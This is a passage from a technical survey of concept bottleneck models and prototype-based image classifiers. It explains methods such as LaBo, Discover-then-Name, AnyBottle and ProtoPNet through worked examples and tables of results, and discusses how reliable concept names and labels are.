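| Black mask | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.95 | 2.1 | 1.15 | 0.6 | **−0.35** |
| Two wings | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.10 | 1.9 | 0.80 | 0.7 | −0.40 |

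In round 1, "pointed red crest" has coverage scores of 1 for itself, 0.9 for the other crest phrase, 0.4 for the mask and 0.3 for the wings. These sum to 2.6, and adding its D of −0.64 gives 1.96, the highest total of the four phrases. In round 2, the other crest phrase adds almost no coverage. "Black mask" raises its own coverage from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.6, but its D of −0.95 makes the net change −0.35. Every remaining phrase would now lower the total, which is possible because D is never positive. LaBo has to select two phrases, so it adds the one that lowers the total least.

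Selecting on discriminability alone would have added the second crest phrase, which merely repeats the first, and selecting on coverage alone would have added "two wings", which fits every bird.

On 11 datasets, this selection helped mainly when training images were scarce. With one image per class, accuracy averaged 63.0%, compared with 59.2% for a random choice among the same candidates. With all the training images, the averages were 85.7% and 85.1%. Choosing the phrases with the highest CLIP scores for the class gave lower accuracy than random choice in both cases.

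Yang and colleagues also had people judge the phrases with the largest weights, five for each of 20 classes per dataset. Factuality is the share of ten pictures of the class that the phrase describes, according to the annotators. Groundability is the same share for the ten pictures that CLIP matches best with the phrase, whatever their class. The averages over the 11 datasets were:

| | LaBo | Random selection |
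|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown words | 10.2% | 10.5% |

Low factuality is partly unavoidable, since a photograph may not show a hen's white chest. Low groundability is more worrying, because people recognised a concept in only one or two of the ten pictures that should show it best. Blurry CIFAR pictures lowered the figures somewhat, but groundability was little better for the bird photographs, at 15.6%. LaBo's selection also reduced groundability on average, although it helped on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues suspect the reduction occurs because the selection favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

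### Typical faults

In the published examples, some of the phrases with the largest weights are irrelevant or wrong. For the Barberton daisy, one of the top three phrases is about the city the flower is named after. Another gives its scientific name as *Taraxacum officinale*, which is the dandelion. For the horse in CIFAR-10, one of the top three is a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo". The flower classifier was still 99.4% accurate, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed these faults.

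| Fault | Example | Filter or remedy | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-visual fact | An aircraft "first flown in 1985" | Prompts that ask for visible features, a minimum CLIP score | Facts whose wording matches the picture, such as "member of the daisy family" |
| Phrase that names the class | "a car" for automobile | Text search, similarity to class names | Partial names, such as "a poodle" |
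| Duplicate | "the ocean" and "the sea" | Maximum similarity between phrases | Different wordings of one feature that fall just below the cut-off |
| Phrase that CLIP can't detect | "long legs" in tiny pictures | Minimum CLIP score, learnability test | Phrases for which CLIP gives high scores to the wrong pictures |

No filter in the last row compares CLIP's judgments with a person's. The learnability test checks that the detector agrees with CLIP, so a detector that copies CLIP's mistakes passes.

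### A tree of parts, attributes and values

Free-form descriptions are hard to compare across classes because GPT-3 may mention the beak of one bird and the habitat of another. *LLM-based Hierarchical Concept Decomposition for Interpretable Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Qu and Yatskar, 2024) uses GPT-4 to describe every class in a domain, such as flowers or dogs, with the same parts and attributes. GPT-4 first splits the object into parts and subparts, then lists three to seven attributes for each part, and finally assigns values to each attribute for each class. In follow-up prompts, it separates alternatives ("black or white" becomes two values) and removes repetitions.

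One branch for the dandelion describes the peduncle, the stalk that carries the flower:

- Flower
  - Structure
    - Peduncle
      - Length: 15–60 cm
      - Thickness: 2–4 mm
      - Colour: green, sometimes reddish
      - Surface texture: smooth
      - Flexibility: moderate to stiff
      - Other: upright, leafless

This is well organised and botanically sensible, but a photograph without a scale doesn't show whether a stalk is 15 or 60 cm long, and no photograph shows how stiff the stalk is.

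Each part has its own linear classifier, which predicts the class from CLIP's scores for that part's phrases. The classifiers' probabilities are added up for each class, and the final prediction is the class with the highest total. In the only example that Qu and Yatskar print in full, the classifier for the nectary, a small gland inside the flower, identified a dandelion with a probability of 100%, and the classifier for the ovary did so with 82%. Neither organ is likely to be visible in an ordinary photograph, so these classifiers probably respond to the whole flower.

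The example also gives each value's contribution to the decision. The peduncle's eight values each contribute between 11.7% and 13.2%, close to the 12.5% that equal shares would give, so a reader can't tell which property of the peduncle mattered. Qu and Yatskar found similarly uniform contributions throughout their part classifiers.

More detailed scores improved accuracy up to a point. A single linear classifier for 20 bird species reached 78.5% accuracy with one score for each main part, 83.6% with scores for all parts, 84.1% with scores for attributes and 83.1% with scores for single values. The claim that the tree is easier to understand remains untested because there was no time for a study with human judges.

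### Sharing concepts between classes

LaBo selects phrases for each class separately, so "four legs" can appear once for the deer and again for the horse. Label-free CBM pools the phrases of all classes, which lets a concept about trucks influence the score for a horse. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) links each concept only to the classes it fits.

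They show GPT-4o a few varied photographs of each class along with the question, so that its answers describe visible features. They then compare phrases by their CLIP scores on the training images rather than by their wording. If two phrases score almost the same on every image, one replaces the other and is assigned to the classes of both. In CIFAR-10, "headlights" is assigned to cars and trucks, "hooves" to deer and horses, and "a beak" only to birds.

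The two lists of scores must have a cosine similarity above 0.9996 or higher, depending on the dataset. The cut-off probably has to be this high because CLIP's scores are nearly all positive and vary little, which makes even unrelated phrases look similar. Scores can also agree because two parts, such as a bumper and a headlight, always appear together, so phrases with different meanings could be merged.

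An image gets the label 1 for a concept only if its CLIP score is above 0.2 and its class is linked to the concept. The class requirement prevents false labels such as headlights on a horse. However, if a concept is linked to only one class, its label can be 1 only for images of that class, and its detector may learn to recognise the class. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one such exclusive concept per class instead of none, accuracy rose sharply, and it levelled off after two. Exclusive concepts could be raising accuracy by supplying useful detail or by acting as class detectors.

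Over 11 datasets, the method averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts. Label-free CBM reached 72.9% with 718 and LaBo 72.8% with 7,900. A model with 8,192 concepts discovered inside a network and named afterwards reached 77.3%.

To compare vocabularies of such different sizes, Zhao and colleagues propose concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25

Here m is the number of concepts and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell all classes apart. For 200 bird species, k is 8, because 2⁸ = 256. A bird classifier with 70% accuracy and 512 concepts has a CEA of 70 / 3^0.25 = 53.2%. With 4,096 concepts and the same accuracy, its CEA is 49.5%, so eight times as many concepts lower it by less than four points. Shorter lists have a higher CEA at the same accuracy, but a list of meaningless phrases has the same CEA as a list of good ones if the two are equally long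 and equally accurate.

### Selection compared, and a test with random phrases

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, arrange the classes in a tree. The model first decides, for example, between animals and vehicles, then between groups of animals, and each decision has its own short list of concepts. They compared five ways of choosing these lists:

| Strategy | Prefers phrases that | CIFAR-10 | Actions (UCF101) | Birds (CUB) |
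|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 81.3% | 81.8% | 57.5% |
| Similarity | Have the highest average CLIP scores | 83.8% | 80.9% | 52.1% |
| Orthogonality | Differ most from one another | 79.3% | 77.5% | 61.6% |
| Submodular | Are informative and varied, as in LaBo | 87.2% | 83.3% | 59.7% |
| Lasso | Have large weights in a sparse classifier | 92.3% | 85.4% | 65.8% |

Choosing phrases by similarity does worse than choosing them at random on two of the three datasets. Phrases that fit every picture score highest but don't help tell classes apart, and Wang and Paschke add that the selected phrases tend to repeat one another. Lasso fits a linear classifier to the scores of all candidates, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keeps the phrases whose absolute weights add up to the most. It performs clearly better, which is less surprising than it looks because it selects phrases for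 nearly the same task that is used to evaluate them. It would keep "cargo bed", for example, if that phrase's score happened to separate horses from deer.

Meaningless words can help in the same way, as the animal concepts probably did in street scenes. Wang and Paschke measured this effect by replacing the concepts with strings of one to five random dictionary words. An ordinary bottleneck with 60 such strings reached 89.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for LaBo's concepts. For birds, with 400 concepts, the gap was 13 points (52.2% with random strings, 65.1% with LaBo's concepts).

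The tree depends more on the words because each decision uses only a few concepts. On CIFAR-10, it scored 76.5% with random strings and 91.6% with real concepts. Wang and Paschke still found concepts in its explanations that the picture didn't show, such as "orange streaks" on a belted kingfisher.

Random strings are a useful baseline for any vocabulary, but the comparison requires training the model twice. The CBM-Suite framework offers an entropy-based measure for judging a vocabulary before any training.

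A vocabulary can also be too general. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that expresses both the image and each class name as concept scores, then predicts the class whose scores best match the image's. This lets it recognise classes it wasn't trained on. With a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, it nearly matched CLIP on CIFAR-10 (95.3% against 96.2%) but did much worse on birds (36.3% against 62.3%). The researchers suspect that the vocabulary lacks the details that distinguish bird species. With concepts written for these species and training on bird photographs, the model reached 75.0%, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new concepts and how much from the training.

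In another test, Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts that an object detector had found in each test image. Accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they shuffled which name went with which score and raised the same number of scores, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the names clearly mattered. But for the training images, they had asked the detector only about concepts written for the correct class. If they did the same for the test images, the detected concepts revealed much about the correct class.

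Asking only about the concepts of the correct class also leaves every other concept unlabeled. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues marked all of these as absent, so a missing label can't be told apart from a negative one, as in the 2013 texture dataset.

### Labels from foundation models and from people

Even a perfect list of words is of little use if the model that scores the images can't recognise what they describe. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested recognition separately by giving every model the vocabulary of an existing annotated dataset, so that any errors came from recognition and not from badly chosen words.

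They used three datasets: Shapes3D, with computer-generated coloured objects, CelebA, with faces of celebrities, and the bird photographs of CUB. Three models supplied concept labels: CLIP, Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase, and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Precision measures how many of a model's labels were right, and recall how many of the true labels it found:

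| Labels from | Shapes3D, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The results are worst for the simplest images. Words for colours and shapes must have appeared many times in every model's training data, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the images' artificial look caused the poor results. The good results for birds also need some caution, because CUB's reference labels are imperfect.

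Debole and colleagues then trained complete classifiers to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D and to predict the recorded gender in CelebA and the species in CUB. The first number in each cell is the F1 score for the final label, which combines precision and recall. The second is the AUC for the concepts, which measures how well a concept's score ranks images that have the concept above images that don't. Both have a maximum of 1.

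| Classifier | Concept labels from | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | People or the dataset's makers | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Label-free CBM predicts labels about as well as the ordinary CBM on all three datasets, but its concepts are far less accurate. In Shapes3D it nearly always detects the red pill, but its scores for "red" and the other concepts are mostly unreliable, so its explanations for these correct answers would be wrong. On CUB, the better labels from Grounding DINO gave VLG-CBM much better concepts, but it predicted the species less well than Label-free CBM did.

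The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because random scores normally have an AUC of 0.5. Values near 0.25 would mean that the scores tend to be reversed, or that the study computed the measure in an unusual way. The ordering of the classifiers is more reliable than the values, and the separate comparison of labels supports that ordering for CLIP. Debole and colleagues expect larger models to label concepts better but use more computing power, so their figures describe the labelling models that CBM researchers were using, not the best available.

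## Concepts found inside a network and named afterwards

A language model can write a phrase for something that the image encoder doesn't detect. Researchers can avoid this problem by first finding patterns that recur in a network's features, then keeping the ones that help with the task, and naming them last. The network can detect patterns found this way, but nobody knows in advance what they will mean or whether they will have a simple name.

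### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for about three million web images. Their main version has 8,192 dictionary entries. Each entry k has a dictionary vector pₖ, which lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so they could look for the nearest word. With T as CLIP's text encoder and the 20,000 most frequent English words as candidates, the name of entry k is the word v with the highest value of

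cos(pₖ, T(v)).

This works because pₖ points in the same direction as the image vector the decoder would reconstruct if only entry k were active, so the nearest word should suit the caption of such an image.

A sparse linear label predictor then uses the activations of the 8,192 entries as concept scores. Rao and colleagues used the same concept layer for four datasets and retrained only the label predictor. Their model reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for Label-free CBM and 68.9% for LaBo, whose vocabularies were written for that task. On CIFAR-100, LaBo was more accurate, at 69.1% compared with 67.5%.

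To check the names, Rao and colleagues sampled 15 entries with high, medium or low similarity between the dictionary vector and the word. For each entry, participants looked at the 12 images that activated it most and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the word described it. Across 22 responses, participants rated the dictionary entries higher than single units of CLIP, but the ratings fell as the similarity fell. In the low group, which represents about a quarter of the dictionary, some entries had no concept that people could recognise, though the label predictor can use them as freely as any others.

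The names also depend on the word list. Two entries received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the list, each entry got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the entries were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of the matching type. Someone who read "lisbon" in an explanation would think the model had recognised a city. Changing the names does not change the scores or predictions.

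Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names were good enough to act on. They trained a classifier to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using training photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. The classifier used five concepts for each class:

- Landbird: sparrow, parrot, crow, forest, "clic"
- Waterbird: gull, ducks, landing, beach, canoeing

On test images with mixed backgrounds, the classifier was 82.8% accurate. Removing the five concepts whose names don't refer to birds raised this to 89.4%, while removing the bird concepts lowered it to 60.8%. The names separated birds from backgrounds fairly well, even though one of them, "clic", means nothing. But even without the non-bird concepts, the classifier recognised only 71.3% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 91.4% of those on water, so a concept called "gull" probably still responds partly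 to the sea.

### Fewer concepts per image

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of concepts used in each prediction. Its method finds concepts by matrix factorisation, which approximates a network's features as sums of a limited set of vectors with no negative entries. A gate then sets a concept's score for an image to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that concept. On ImageNet, the method used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image, whereas Label-free CBM used 4,238 of 4,521. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 78.1% for Label-free CBM and 80.9% for the original network.

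However, the concepts differ from image to image, so reviewing the whole vocabulary still means looking at 3,000 patterns. Schrodi and colleagues named concepts by hand for only the first ten ImageNet classes, and they call manual naming the main limitation of their method. In one explanation involving a stingray, the concepts include "dotted ray skin", "sand ground" and one they could only label "?".

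### How AnyBottle selects concepts

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) shrink the vocabulary in *ANYBOTTLE*. They start with a sparse autoencoder for image patches that has 8,192 unnamed dictionary entries. They also train a small black-box network, the teacher, to predict the class from the same encoder's features. The student is a linear classifier that receives only the selected concepts. An image's score for a concept is the highest activation in any of its patches.

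The method adds concepts in rounds:

1. It fits the teacher's outputs by least squares, using the concepts selected so far and a constant. The residual R is the part of the outputs that this fit fails to reproduce.
2. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds their "blind spots", the patches that matter for the teacher's prediction but not for the student's.
3. It lists the dictionary entries that are most active in the blind spots, drops those found in fewer than three images, and keeps up to 30 candidates.
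4. It scores the candidates and adds the best one.
5. It retrains the student, then starts the next round unless the student has caught up with the teacher or stopped improving.

The score of candidate j is

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ lists the candidate's scores on all training images, and R has one row per image and one column per class. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

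This example of a round uses invented numbers, four images and one class, chainsaw, to show what scores highly under the formula. The concept names are only for the reader, since the entries have none at this stage. The teacher's chainsaw output is 4 for a photograph of a chainsaw and 0 for photographs of a gas pump, a golf ball and a church. The only concept so far is "machine", which scores 1 for the chainsaw and the gas pump and 0 for the other two. The best fit from this concept predicts 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the residual is 2, −2, 0 and 0.

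| Candidate | Chainsaw | Gas pump | Golf ball | Church | cᵀR | ‖c‖ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothed chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | **2.00** |
| Hand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Red plastic | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11.18 | 0.89 |
| Daylight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The method adds "toothed chain". The next fit gives it a weight of 4 and "machine" a weight of 0, which reproduces the teacher exactly. Dividing by ‖c‖ keeps "red plastic" from being chosen just because its activations are larger. A second "machine" concept with the same activations as the first would get a score of 0, because the fit has already used everything it could contribute. The method therefore rejects exact duplicates without comparing words, unlike the filters for vocabularies written by language models.

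In the experiment on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, round 11 added a toothed-chain concept that improved recognition of chainsaws. Round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped the classifier recognize golf balls.

### Stopping early on easy images

After selecting the concepts, Stammer and colleagues train the final label predictor with nested dropout. At each training step, they draw a random number l, keep the first l concepts selected, and set the rest to 0. The predictor thus learns to work with different numbers of concepts, such as the first five or the first thirty.

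The model can add concepts one at a time and stop once the probability of its top class passes a chosen threshold. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it passed 50% only after five concepts and needed 14 to reach 95%. Because the stopping rule depends on the model's own confidence, a confidently wrong prediction also gets a short explanation.

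### Accuracy and vocabulary size

Stammer and colleagues compared the full method with a version that picks concepts at random. The gap is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with every class counting equally:

| Images | Classes | Concepts | Gap | Concepts, random choice | Gap, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
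| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
| Average | | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

On the first five datasets, a linear probe on the same dictionary uses 16 to 60 times as many concepts as the full method. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the probe's count includes every entry active on at least five test images and the probe isn't required to use fewer. Choosing concepts at random is a harder baseline to beat. On the same datasets, it matched the full method's accuracy, with an average gap of about 0.1 points for both, but needed more than twice as many concepts.

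For these five datasets, the careful selection mainly shortens the list. It also makes the concepts more coherent. A consistency score, which measures how similar the image regions that most activate a concept are to each other, averaged 0.36 over all six datasets with the full method and 0.27 with random choice.

The size of the scores is also informative. When Stammer and colleagues allowed only hard scores, the method selected more concepts on every dataset, for example 90 instead of 34 on Imagenette.

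Skin lesions were much harder. The method kept 447 concepts, about half of the active dictionary, and still fell 2.2 points short of a teacher that was itself weak. The autoencoder had learned from web photographs, which look nothing like close-ups of skin. The gap was 12.4 points before Stammer and colleagues fine-tuned it on the lesion images. Some of the resulting concepts are hard to interpret, such as "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", because the images that activate them most strongly vary considerably. The method can't explain why body hair helps to identify a lesion, because it selects whatever reproduces the teacher's outputs. If the teacher relies on a misleading correlation in the training images, the student will copy it.

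### Naming by experiment

Naming a unit by comparing it once with a word list takes little computation but is unreliable. For example, the method in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) works only as well as the CLIP-based tool that names its units.

Fine-grained concepts are especially hard to name this way. In the dictionary that Wittenmayer and colleagues trained, the early entries capture broad concepts and the later ones add detail. The nearest word worked well for the broad entries but failed for many of the detailed ones, so Wittenmayer and colleagues also considered the related broader concept, such as "turtle" for "leatherback turtle". To check the automatic names, they asked people to label each concept in one or two words and measured how similar the two sets of names were.

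Stammer and colleagues instead use an agent, a multimodal language model that can run experiments on a concept. It starts from a written summary of the four images that activate the concept most. It can then generate new images or edit existing ones and measure how the activation changes. If a concept responds to a red fire engine, for example, the agent can recolour the engine to see whether the redness matters. It is instructed to consider shape, texture, colour, part and background separately. After at most 25 rounds, it has to name and describe the concept and state its confidence. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a similar agent with more freedom to design its experiments.

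Such experiments are impractical for 8,192 entries but feasible for a few dozen, which is one reason to select concepts before naming them. The agent may skip the experiments if the first images seem decisive to it, and it still makes mistakes. It named one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the strongest images seem to show a chainsaw's handle and trigger housing.

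That name is particularly misleading because Imagenette contains both gas pumps and chainsaws. A person who saw "fuel nozzle" in the explanation for a chainsaw would assume the model had misread the image. If they then set the score to 0, they would remove good evidence for the correct class. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, and they leave a systematic test to future work.

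### Names chosen by participants

People can also name the concepts from the start, and their agreement shows how recognisable the concepts are. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran such a study in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* with BotCL, a model that learns its concepts together with the task. BotCL has a fixed number of concepts, 50 for birds. For each one it computes an attention map, which marks where the concept appears, and condenses the map into a score between 0 and 1. Additional losses push images of the same class towards similar scores, make each concept's regions look alike across images, and keep the concepts distinct. On the bird photographs of CUB, BotCL was 74.0% accurate, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network.

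Participants looked at images with one concept's regions marked and chose the phrases that described it best from a prepared list, or "None of them". Each concept had 20 participants for handwritten digits and 30 for birds. Wang and colleagues computed three measures:

- Discovery rate is the share of responses other than "None of them".
- Consistency is the share of all pairs of participants who chose exactly the same phrases.
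- Overlap measures how similar the responses to different concepts were, as mutual information, so lower is better.

For comparison, participants also judged regions that the researchers had marked by hand and random scribbles:

| Images | Regions | Discovery rate | Consistency | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Marked by hand | 100% | 83.8% | 0.07 |
| Digits | BotCL | 82.5% | 58.1% | 0.20 |
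| Digits | Random | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.44 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% | 0.51 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% | 0.55 |
| Birds | Random | 21.2% | 19.8% | 0.57 |

For birds, BotCL came close to the hand-marked regions on the first two measures. Agreement between people was 53.0% for BotCL and only 59.5% even for the hand-marked regions. Overlap is of little use for judging the bird concepts, because it is almost the same for hand-marked and random regions.

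Even when people agree on a concept's name, the concept may also cover other things. Wang and colleagues tested whether concepts had a single meaning, using artificial images in which they knew every shape. With 15 concepts, BotCL classified 99.8% of these images correctly, but a single concept often covered several shapes, and the concepts' purity was 0.74 out of 1. Simple clustering of the network's features, which ignores the task, gave a purity of 0.98 but only 74.7% accuracy. In this test, training the concepts for the task improved accuracy but made the concepts harder for a person to interpret.

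### Names as a constraint on the search

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) return to choosing the names first, but use the network's features to determine what each one contributes. Their method explains a finished classifier without changing it, so it doesn't create a bottleneck. A language model first writes 25 phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To find where each phrase applies, they draw a small red circle at one place in the image after another and record how well CLIP matches each marked image with the phrase.

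These values form a matrix S with one row per image location and one column per phrase. The classifier's own features at the same locations form a matrix A. The method then looks for the matrix W, with no negative entries, that minimises

½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖².

Each column of W is the direction in the classifier's features that best fits one phrase. Ordinary matrix factorisation would learn both W and S, so the columns would have no names. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and uses the classifier's features to work out how strongly each phrase applies at each location.

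To test whether these concepts matter to the classifier, Akash and colleagues inserted the most important ones step by step and measured how quickly the prediction recovered. They also removed them and measured how quickly it failed. Both scores have a maximum of 1:

| Method, on 500 ImageNet classes | Names | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored decomposition | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
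| Same features, S learned freely | No | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE, fitted to the classifier's outputs | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |

Fixing S to the phrases raised the deletion score from 0.507 to 0.902, so the words helped find directions that the classifier depends on. FACE did slightly better without any words by using the classifier's outputs directly. On photographs of diseased retinas, however, the language-anchored method had the higher deletion score, 0.954 against 0.863. In one example, its map for "drusen-like structures" covered the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration.

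Neither score measures whether the names are correct, because both would stay the same if someone swapped "pointy ears" and "whiskers". CLIP's maps tie each phrase to a direction during fitting, but the maps for new images come only from the classifier's features. Akash and colleagues found that the concept scores changed considerably after fitting, which they take as a sign that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts matter. The change also means that a map labelled "pointy ears" can shift away from the places where CLIP found pointy ears.

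### Fit to the task and control over meaning

Discovered concepts suit the network because they come from its own features, and AnyBottle shows that a few dozen can replace a black box on easy tasks. But users cannot choose which concepts are discovered. A radiologist can insist that a model with a fixed vocabulary report bone spurs, but a discovered vocabulary may not include them. Rao and colleagues found no concepts in their vocabulary as fine as the parts of a bird's body, such as a hooked beak, and they attribute this to the web images used for training.

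Filtering restores some control over which concepts a classifier uses. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a method in which a multimodal model names the entries of a sparse autoencoder from the images that activate them most strongly. A language model then rates the named concepts, and the method drops those that are not visible, don't help to distinguish classes or merely describe the background. This can keep an unwanted concept such as "beach" out of a bird classifier, but only if the name is right, because an entry that responds to beaches but is named "gull" would pass the filter.

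In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further and treat each name as "only a hypothesis" about what the entry detects. GPT-4.1 proposes the name after seeing ten images that activate the entry and ten that don't, including five chosen because they look similar to the first ten. It then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and the researchers train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the autoencoder's activations as concept scores.

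If the name was wrong, the new detector learns the named concept instead of what the original entry detected. That makes the explanation easier to trust, provided that GPT-4.1 labels the images correctly. But the new concept may then differ from the pattern that the original network used, and finding that pattern was the reason for looking inside the network. The change is probably worthwhile for a classifier whose users need to correct particular concepts, but if the goal is to learn how an existing network reaches its answers, it replaces part of what is being studied.

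## Classifiers that tie concepts to image regions

A discovered or written concept usually gets one score for the whole image, which doesn't show where the evidence is. Some classifiers attach each piece of evidence to a region of the image. Semantic bottlenecks do this for street scenes, where the task already requires a label for every pixel. The models below do it when each image gets only one label.

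These models differ in whether the regions have names. Some compare regions with example patches from training photographs. Others start with named parts or concepts, such as "throat", and look for them in the image.

### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which learns from class labels alone, without part annotations. It learns ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. A prototype is a vector that represents a small piece of a typical image, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow.

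A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, one per patch. ProtoPNet then compares every prototype p with all 49 patch vectors z and keeps only the best match:

score(p) = max over z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The closer the best-matching patch is to the prototype, the higher the score. A linear label predictor then computes the class totals.

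The following example has three patches, two prototypes per class, invented distances and an ε of 0.0001:

| Prototype | Squared distance to head patch | To wing patch | To branch patch | Best match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's crest | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | Head | 3.93 |
| Cardinal's wing | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Wing | 2.40 |
| Macaw's beak | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | Head | 1.47 |
| Macaw's wing | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Wing | 1.10 |

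If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the cardinal gets 6.3 points and the macaw 2.6. The explanation shows the bird's head next to the crest from a training photograph, and its wing next to a wing from a training photograph. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.50 for its species' head prototype and 4.39 for the wing prototype.

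Training has three stages:

1. The network and the prototypes learn together, with fixed weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for all others. One extra loss term pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct class, and another pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class.
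3. Only the weights of the label predictor continue to learn, with a penalty that brings the negative ones close to zero. Explanations then rely less on arguments such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a macaw".

The second stage replaces each prototype with the vector of one patch in one photograph, which the user can look at. Until then, a prototype is an arbitrary vector that may not correspond to anything visible. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead.

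On cropped bird photographs, they compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of six networks. The results ranged from 2.9 points better to 3.5 points worse.

Ten prototypes may show fewer than ten different parts. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), unconstrained prototypes drift towards the single region that best separates the classes. Consistent with this, in the original paper's examples, the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a Florida jay were all wings, and the three closest to a cardinal were all heads. Prototypes that show the same part may give much the same reason for a prediction.

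### Splitting a finished classifier into parts

ProtoPNet needs a new layer and a new round of training. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, leave the trained network as it is and divide up the weights of its last layer. In many networks, that layer has one weight vector v per class, and the class score is the average of x · v over all image locations, where x is the feature vector at a location. Tan and colleagues write v as a sum of a few part vectors:

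v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

At every location, x · v is then the sum of x · p₁, x · p₂ and so on. Each part vector has its own heat map, and the averages of the maps add up to the class score. If the three maps for an oriole average 5, 3 and 1, the score is 9, and the first part accounts for 5 of it.

Tan and colleagues find the parts by applying matrix factorisation to the features of a class's training images. With three parts per bird species, the heat maps highlight the head, wing and belly, and with five they also highlight the legs and breast. A weighted sum of the part vectors only approximates v, leaving a remainder. Tan and colleagues divide it among the parts so that each share's heat map resembles that of the part it is added to.

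Most of what separates the classes is in the remainder. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 network, accuracy was only 16.4% with the three original parts per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the remainder back raised it to 75.1%, the same as the original network's, while a ProtoPNet built on that network reached 65.5%. As with the rotation that Adamczyk and colleagues use, the algebra guarantees this accuracy, so it isn't evidence for the explanations. The remainder belongs to the "head" only in the sense that its heat map looks similar.

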